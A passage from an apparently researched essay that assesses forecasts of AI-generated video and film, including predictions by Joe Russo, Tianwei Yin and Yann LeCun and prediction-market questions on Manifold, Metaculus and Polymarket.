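Other reports changed the claim. In the A.V. Club's *Avengers* article, Russo expects a film so convincing that viewers wouldn't know AI had made it, which is a much harder test. Winter Is Coming's *Avengers director Joe Russo thinks we’ll see a fully AI movie* (2023) changes the deadline to two years "or so". It adds that Donald Mustard of Epic Games, who took part in the same conversation, expected such a film even sooner. However, the A.V. Club quotes Mustard as saying he didn't know the timeline for a related idea, a television that inserts the viewer into a film.

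Whether Russo was right depends on what "completely AI" means. If it means only that a computer generated every picture and sound, with people still free to write, select and edit, such a film was possible before the deadline. After Sora's public release in December 2024, anyone willing to assemble a thousand or so short clips could have made one. If it means that AI made the film without human direction, the forecast failed, and even the Hodgson film, 15 months after the deadline, would not have met that definition.

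In late 2025, Cristóbal Valenzuela, the head of Runway, said that 60 or 90 minutes of AI video with consistent characters and story "still isn't possible", but that it soon would be. Runway sells video models, so he had little reason to understate what they could do.

### Five minutes by the end of 2026

Tianwei Yin helped develop CausVid, the fast model that generates video in chunks. In late 2025, Yin predicted that systems would "more efficiently" reach five minutes of video by the following year and could reach an hour soon after by combining existing techniques, according to Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* Yin based this on the savings from generating video frame by frame.

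The forecast makes more sense as a claim about producing several good minutes of video at reasonable cost than as a claim about length alone, because Yin and colleagues had already shown a 14-minute video in 2024.

Research systems such as Reference Forcing have met the forecast in that form, at least in selected examples of continuous scenes. But Scientific American was writing about television on demand, which also needs cuts, new characters and a plot. With a few weeks left, the forecast has not been met by that standard, because the longest single clips from leading commercial services last 30 seconds.

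According to the same article, Disney and OpenAI had announced that Sora would generate videos with more than 200 Disney characters from early 2026, and that Disney+ would stream a selection of them. The plan ended when OpenAI closed Sora.

### What Yann LeCun said before Sora

Shortly before OpenAI announced Sora on 15 February 2024, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's chief AI scientist, said publicly that predicting video didn't work, a claim that seems badly wrong.

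A transcript published by the World Economic Forum shows what LeCun said at its meeting in Davos. The panel took place on 16 January, according to Digital Watch's *The Expanding Universe of Generative Models* (2024), a month before Sora. LeCun was explaining why AI needs to learn from more than text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes:

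$$16{,}000\times3{,}600\times(20\times10^{6})\approx1.2\times10^{15}\text{ bytes}$$

LeCun estimated that this was about 50 times as much data as the largest language models had processed. The difficulty was getting machines to learn from it. He said the obvious method is to corrupt a picture and train a large network to restore it, but that this doesn't work very well for pictures and doesn't work for video either. After nine years of research on video prediction, he concluded that prediction in pixel space "has failed so far".

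In context, LeCun's claim was that networks trained to restore corrupted pictures don't learn how the world works. LeCun can hardly have meant that they produce no good pictures or clips, since diffusion models learn in much the same way. Image generators trained this way were already in wide use in January 2024, and LeCun's own company had shown Make-A-Video in 2022.

LeCun also spoke in Dubai on 13 February, two days before Sora's announcement, according to the programme for the World Governments Summit's *A Conversation with Yann LeCun* (2024). The Davos transcript records the argument more clearly, but speech-recognition software produced it, so some words may be wrong.

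LeCun sometimes put the point too broadly. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture six weeks after Sora was announced, LeCun (2024) wrote that generative prediction "only works for text and other discrete modalities". The slide compares how machines and animals learn, so he may have meant only that generative prediction doesn't work as a way of learning from other kinds of data. Read literally, though, the statement was already false.

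### Making video and understanding the world

LeCun argues that a network that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on details that can't be known. If someone drops a pen, for example, nobody can predict exactly how it will turn in the air, but everyone knows that it will fall.

A diffusion model avoids this problem by generating one possible fall. That is enough for a video, because a viewer needs only one believable version. A robot deciding whether to let go of the pen needs to predict what will happen in every version, and the exact rotation is mostly irrelevant.

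LeCun's alternative is to predict an abstract description of what comes next. Meta released a model of this kind, V-JEPA, in the same month as Sora. It is trained to predict a representation of hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details. Meta reported that this made training 1.5 to 6 times more efficient.

After OpenAI presented Sora as a step towards simulating the physical world, LeCun called generating pixels "a losing proposition" as a way to understand how the world works. Landymore's *OpenAI’s Video-Generating AI Is “Doomed to Failure,” Says Meta’s Top AI Scientist* also quotes him as saying there was "nothing wrong" with it if the aim was to make videos. The Decoder's *OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* adds the technical objection that generative models can't cope with the uncertainty in continuous, high-dimensional data such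 as video.

That objection has not held up about making video, but the question of understanding is still open. Video models still do badly on physics tests, which fits LeCun's view. But those results don't show that a model like V-JEPA would learn more, and Genie 3, which generates pixels, already responds to a user's actions. LeCun set no deadline either. At Davos, the guess for how long the necessary breakthroughs would take ranged from one year to ten.

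LeCun has kept to the main argument since leaving Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion to develop such models. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes an April talk in which he called for abstract models that can predict the results of an action. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that he told a conference that language models are "completely useless" for real signals such as video from industrial sensors. Both talks were mainly about the limits of language models, and neither account reports him denying that AI can make good video.

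### Which forecasts people remember

The individual forecasts are a biased sample of what people expected. A famous scientist who seems to call something impossible a month before it happens makes a good story, as does a Hollywood director who promises AI films within two years. Someone who expected gradual improvement and was roughly right is much less likely to be quoted. Retellings also tend to exaggerate the claims, as the A.V. Club did with Russo's.

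Holz and Russo predicted dates that were too early on at least one reasonable reading, while the researchers surveyed apparently predicted dates that were too late. Two well-known forecasts and one survey task are not enough to establish that people in business exaggerate and scientists are too cautious. Many of the individual forecasters also had something to gain. Holz ran an AI company, Sequoia invested in AI companies, Russo sat on the boards of several, and LeCun was developing a rival approach.

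The surveys avoid part of this problem because Grace chose the questions in advance and published the answers to all of them. But they have their own selection problem, since only 15% to 21% of the researchers contacted took part. Across the full 2016 list, the forecasts were not strikingly good or bad.

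## What prediction markets expected

Forecasting sites record how expectations change as new models come out. On Manifold, traders use play money called mana (Ṁ) to bet YES or NO on a question. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the answer is yes and nothing otherwise, so a price of Ṁ0.30 corresponds to a 30% chance. Forecasters on Metaculus instead submit probabilities, which the site combines into a community prediction.

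### A big-budget movie from one prompt

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Grading my 2018 predictions for 2023* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated what AI would be able to do by 1 January 2028. He gave it a 40% chance of making a short cartoon clip that roughly matched a request, and a 2% chance of making a movie as good as existing big-budget ones.

Alexander also opened a market on the harder task, Manifold's *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full ...* The example prompt asks for a 120-minute crossover of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. The movie should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio film, but it can be recognizable as AI-made as long as it is "pretty good". The system doesn't have to be public if its existence is confirmed. This task is close to the sixth threshold, a feature film from one prompt, but the market requires higher quality.

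| Date | Chance of YES | Recent event |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2024 | About 30% | – |
| Mid-February 2024 | About 40% | Sora's preview |
| May 2025 | 38% | Release of Veo 3 |
| April 2026 | 26% | OpenAI's announcement that it was closing Sora |
| June 2026 | 32% | – |

The jump in February 2024 may overstate the effect of Sora. Alexander noted in *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) that the price had fallen a lot over the winter for no obvious reason. A reader recalled that one trader had left Manifold and sold all their shares. If so, part of the jump may have been a recovery from that sale.

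Over the next 15 months, the public got access to Sora, HunyuanVideo, Wan and Veo 3, but the price hardly changed. One trader on Manifold took the lack of reaction to Veo 3 as a sign that the market was well calibrated, and another replied that a flat price could mean many things. If nothing had improved, the price should have drifted down as the deadline approached. The flat price therefore suggests that the new models roughly offset the shrinking time left.

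At least one trader bet on NO because of Sora's closure and later wondered if the bet had been hasty. By June 2026 the price had recovered to 32%, with 4,463 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. A month later, a YouTube film-maker used language models to direct the Hodgson film.

### Why traders disagreed

Some traders argued that each doubling of video length gets easier, because a model has to learn a lot about motion to get from one second to two but very little to get from one hour to two. The argument is less convincing for models that extend their own output, because their errors build up and they can lose information about characters who leave the picture.

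Around early 2025, a sceptic on Manifold wrote that Sora had no object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist while out of sight, and that nobody knew how to add it. Another trader replied that larger models might be enough. By this trader's estimate, Sora was about the size of HunyuanVideo, which has 13 billion parameters, while GPT-4 had about 2 trillion, so video models could grow more than a hundredfold. The trader also expected training runs to keep doubling in size every five or six months. After ten doublings, a 2028 model would be about 1,000 times "more powerful" than Sora.

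Ten doublings would take 50 to 60 months, but only 47 months separate Sora's preview from January 2028, so a factor of a few hundred is more realistic. Video also doesn't improve in proportion to computation. In Besnier and colleagues' driving models, 450 times as many parameters reduced the loss by about a third. MAGI-2 has 37 times as many parameters as HunyuanVideo but uses only about twice as many for each token, and its clips are still limited to 30 seconds.

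The sceptic compared training to looking for a needle in a haystack, and said a bigger model only makes the haystack bigger. Someone else objected that training doesn't search at random, because each step moves the model closer to the goal. The driving results count against the sceptic here, since only the largest model kept its difficult scene coherent. But the trader who relied on scale had also cited Google's game simulator GameNGen as an example of object permanence, and the sceptic pointed out that a barrel vanishes in the first five seconds of the demo.

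Many traders expected a chain of models to make the movie. Alexander had described a crude version in February 2024. GPT-4 would write a plot summary and expand it into a 100-point outline, and Sora would generate a minute of video for each point. He thought this needed incremental improvements rather than a breakthrough. One reader spent weeks trying to get GPT-4 to write a detective plot with working clues, then gave up. GPT-4 could not even produce a causally connected outline of the first Harry Potter book.

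In May 2025, a trader said they had a script for a similar chain and could run it with $3,000 of Google credit once Veo 3 was available to developers. The trader warned that Veo couldn't keep characters or voices consistent and that choosing the shots takes "a director's eye". The Hodgson film used much the same approach 14 months later, with about $5,100 worth of footage, and had trouble with both faces and shot planning.

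Another suggestion was to generate many clips and have a second model discard the bad ones, so that even a success rate of one in 50 might be enough. The Hodgson film casts doubt on this, because shots that had failed once tended to fail again and the supervising language model often missed what was wrong.

Traders generally agreed that such a chain would count if a person supplied only one short prompt. One trader proposed testing whether somebody could make 1,000 different movies with 20 seconds of prompting for each.

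In spring 2026, a trading bot put the chance at 12% to 15%. It commented that good clips lack character development, directing, acting and a story that holds together for two hours. It also treated Sora's closure as a sign that the leading company had given up on video. Other traders thought OpenAI was cutting costs, an explanation that fits later reporting better. The closure is therefore weak evidence about what the best models can do.

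FutureSearch's *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full ...*, an analysis by a company that builds AI forecasters, calls the criteria a "highly demanding conjunction". If a movie has to meet four independent requirements, each with a 71% chance, the chance of meeting all four is

$$0.71^4\approx 0.25$$

The requirements aren't independent, since a better language model would probably improve both the story and the directing. Meeting all of them is therefore more likely than this calculation implies.

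### Five seconds of a moving animal

The social scientist Jacy Reese Anthis asked for much less video. Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?* required only a five-second clip of one animal in action. Walking, standing or sitting down did not count, but a slithering snake or a jumping whale would. There were four other main conditions:

- Most of the animal has to be visible.
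- There has to be more than one such clip, although a company may select the best from many attempts.
- If the clip appeared among 20 clips presented as real, fewer than 10% of casual, attentive viewers would suspect it.
- The model can't simply reproduce real footage.

Anthis wanted to know whether a model had learned roughly how animals look and move, even if it often failed. To avoid a conflict of interest, Anthis promised not to trade.

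After Sora's preview, the price reached 93%, although Anthis had said that none of the clips qualified. Anthis thought the best was of a dalmatian, which only walked and passed through some window blinds. The price on Manifold was 66% in September 2024 and 48% in mid-December, and the market then resolved NO.

The Brier scores for these three prices show how costly the early enthusiasm was:

$$0.93^2\approx0.86\qquad 0.66^2\approx0.44\qquad 0.48^2\approx0.23$$

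Two weeks before the deadline, the market was only slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25.

Anthis repeated the question with a deadline one year later, in Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?* This version added that running would probably not count unless the clip was exceptionally good. As the deadline passed, traders posted videos that they thought qualified, including about two dozen made with Sora. Anthis did not watch all of them but explained the problems with several:

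| Clip | Anthis's assessment |
|---|---|
| Dalmatian on an obstacle course | Legs pass through solid objects |
| Wildlife documentary made with Veo 3.1 | Some of the best movement, but almost all walking |
| Snake in a grocery store | Not obviously fake, but only a second or two is visible |
| Snake in a desert | Closest to qualifying, but too short, slow and simple |
| Whale jumping | Under five seconds, and the fins may be too stiff |
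| Snow leopard attacking a goat | Good leopard, but the goat moves like a rag doll |

The market resolved NO on 30 January 2026. One trader had asked why the Sora clips should not count, and others thought a few realistic clips should be enough. Anthis agreed that a few would be enough but had not seen one that met every condition.

Traders also argued about the originality rule. One said it was impossible to satisfy, because a cat on a bicycle would be new but unrealistic, while anything realistic would resemble existing footage. Anthis was willing to assume that most clips from Veo and Sora were new, so this rule did not decide the result.

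The NO result is weaker evidence of the models' limits than it appears, because Anthis rejected several clips mainly for being too short or showing the wrong kind of movement. Users of Sora's app could make ten-second clips, and better prompts might have produced one that qualified. But the clips with more complicated movement contained obvious errors.

Nobody ran the 20-clip test, and the 10% limit would have been strict. In three of the 2026 studies covered earlier, people called 23% to 33% of real clips fake. Those people knew that some clips were generated, so viewers who expected only real footage would probably have been less suspicious. Anthis acknowledged that the result would depend on how much viewers were thinking about AI.

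### When the public would get Sora

Metaculus' *When will OpenAI publicly release Sora, its text-to-video model?* (2024) opened on 16 April 2024, two months after OpenAI previewed Sora. At one point, the median forecast from its 15 forecasters was a release on 9 February 2025. Together, they gave a 25% chance of a release before 22 December 2024 and a 25% chance of one after 11 May 2025.

OpenAI released Sora to paying subscribers on 9 December 2024, 13 days before the start of the forecast's middle half and two months before its median. If the forecast dates from October 2024, it was slightly too pessimistic.

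The records give two possible dates for this forecast, October 2024 and February 2025. If it dates from February, forecasters were still predicting a release two months after it had happened. They did the same later that year. In July 2025, the Metaculus median was 11 July 2025. Between August and October, the question was still open and the estimate had moved to after 30 December 2025.

The December launch excluded free users and much of Europe, so it may not have met the question's definition of a public release. It's also possible that nobody had closed the question. Metaculus had scheduled its resolution for 1 January 2026, but the final answer is unclear, so nobody can score the forecast properly.

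The betting site Polymarket had a similar question with a clearer definition. According to Struct's *OpenAI Sora public release in 2024*, Sora had to be open to the general public by the end of 2024. An open beta or waiting list would count, but a private test would not. The December launch appears to qualify under that wording. The market attracted 368 traders and $121,000 in trades.

### An AI film at number one

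A 2022 Metaculus question concerns when an original, wholly AI-generated feature film will rank #1 on a popular streaming service. In October 2025, the median forecast from its 173 forecasters was 28 June 2029, and the middle half ran from January 2027 to July 2038. They gave a 5.4% chance that it would not happen before 2200.

That median was only one day earlier than the Metaculus forecast from August, although OpenAI had released Sora 2 in between. The number of forecasters had not changed, so the steady median may mean that few people had updated their forecasts.

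Besides technical ability, reaching number one requires a streaming service to accept the film and enough people to watch it. Viewers might avoid a good film because AI made it or watch a bad one out of curiosity. "Wholly AI-generated" is also as ambiguous as "completely AI" in Joe Russo's movie forecast.

The related Metaculus question *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* (2023) is about critical success instead of popularity. In March 2025, the median prediction of its 100 forecasters was July 2030, about a year later than the median for a streaming hit.

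### How much the prices can show

Small bets could move the movie market, even though its trades totaled Ṁ12 million by April 2026. One bet of Ṁ1,000 lowered the price from 38% to 34%, according to Manifold. The site offers new users that amount to start trading, and the bet had almost half the effect of Sora's preview. Changes of a few points therefore may not reflect any news.

Play money also gives traders less reason to correct a bad price, especially when they have to wait until 2028 for the result. They can sell earlier, but then their profit depends on what other traders will pay. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that many people were guessing what others would guess.

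*Will Google have the best Text-to-Video AI at the end of October*, an Orrery page that tracks a real-money market, warns that so little money was available for trading that price changes could be noise.

On Metaculus, old forecasts can distort the community prediction. In March 2025, the forecast for when a critically acclaimed AI film would appear still included a 4.4% chance that one had appeared before 2024.

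Prices on Manifold also reflect traders' guesses about how Alexander, who decides the result, will judge. If there is a 50% chance that AI can make a watchable movie from one prompt by 2028, and a 50% chance that Alexander would consider such a movie good enough, the price should be about 25%. A trader who is more optimistic about AI but expects a stricter judge could arrive at the same number. Some traders feared that Alexander would accept a movie in which characters' legs blend together, while others expected a NO even for a decent one. Some opened separate markets on how he would decide.

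Another market, Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality ...*, required only the quality of *The Room*, a famously bad film. It stood at 68% in September 2024, far above any price listed for the high-quality version. Much of the doubt about the main question therefore seems to have been about quality rather than whether AI could make a full-length movie at all.

A critic called Metaculus's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about AI "near chance". Metaculus replied that even the Brier score of 0.207 behind that claim was better than a coin flip, and it reported better results on questions with a numerical answer or a date. But Metaculus was assessing its own forecasts, and an average over many AI questions is weak evidence of its accuracy on a few questions about video.
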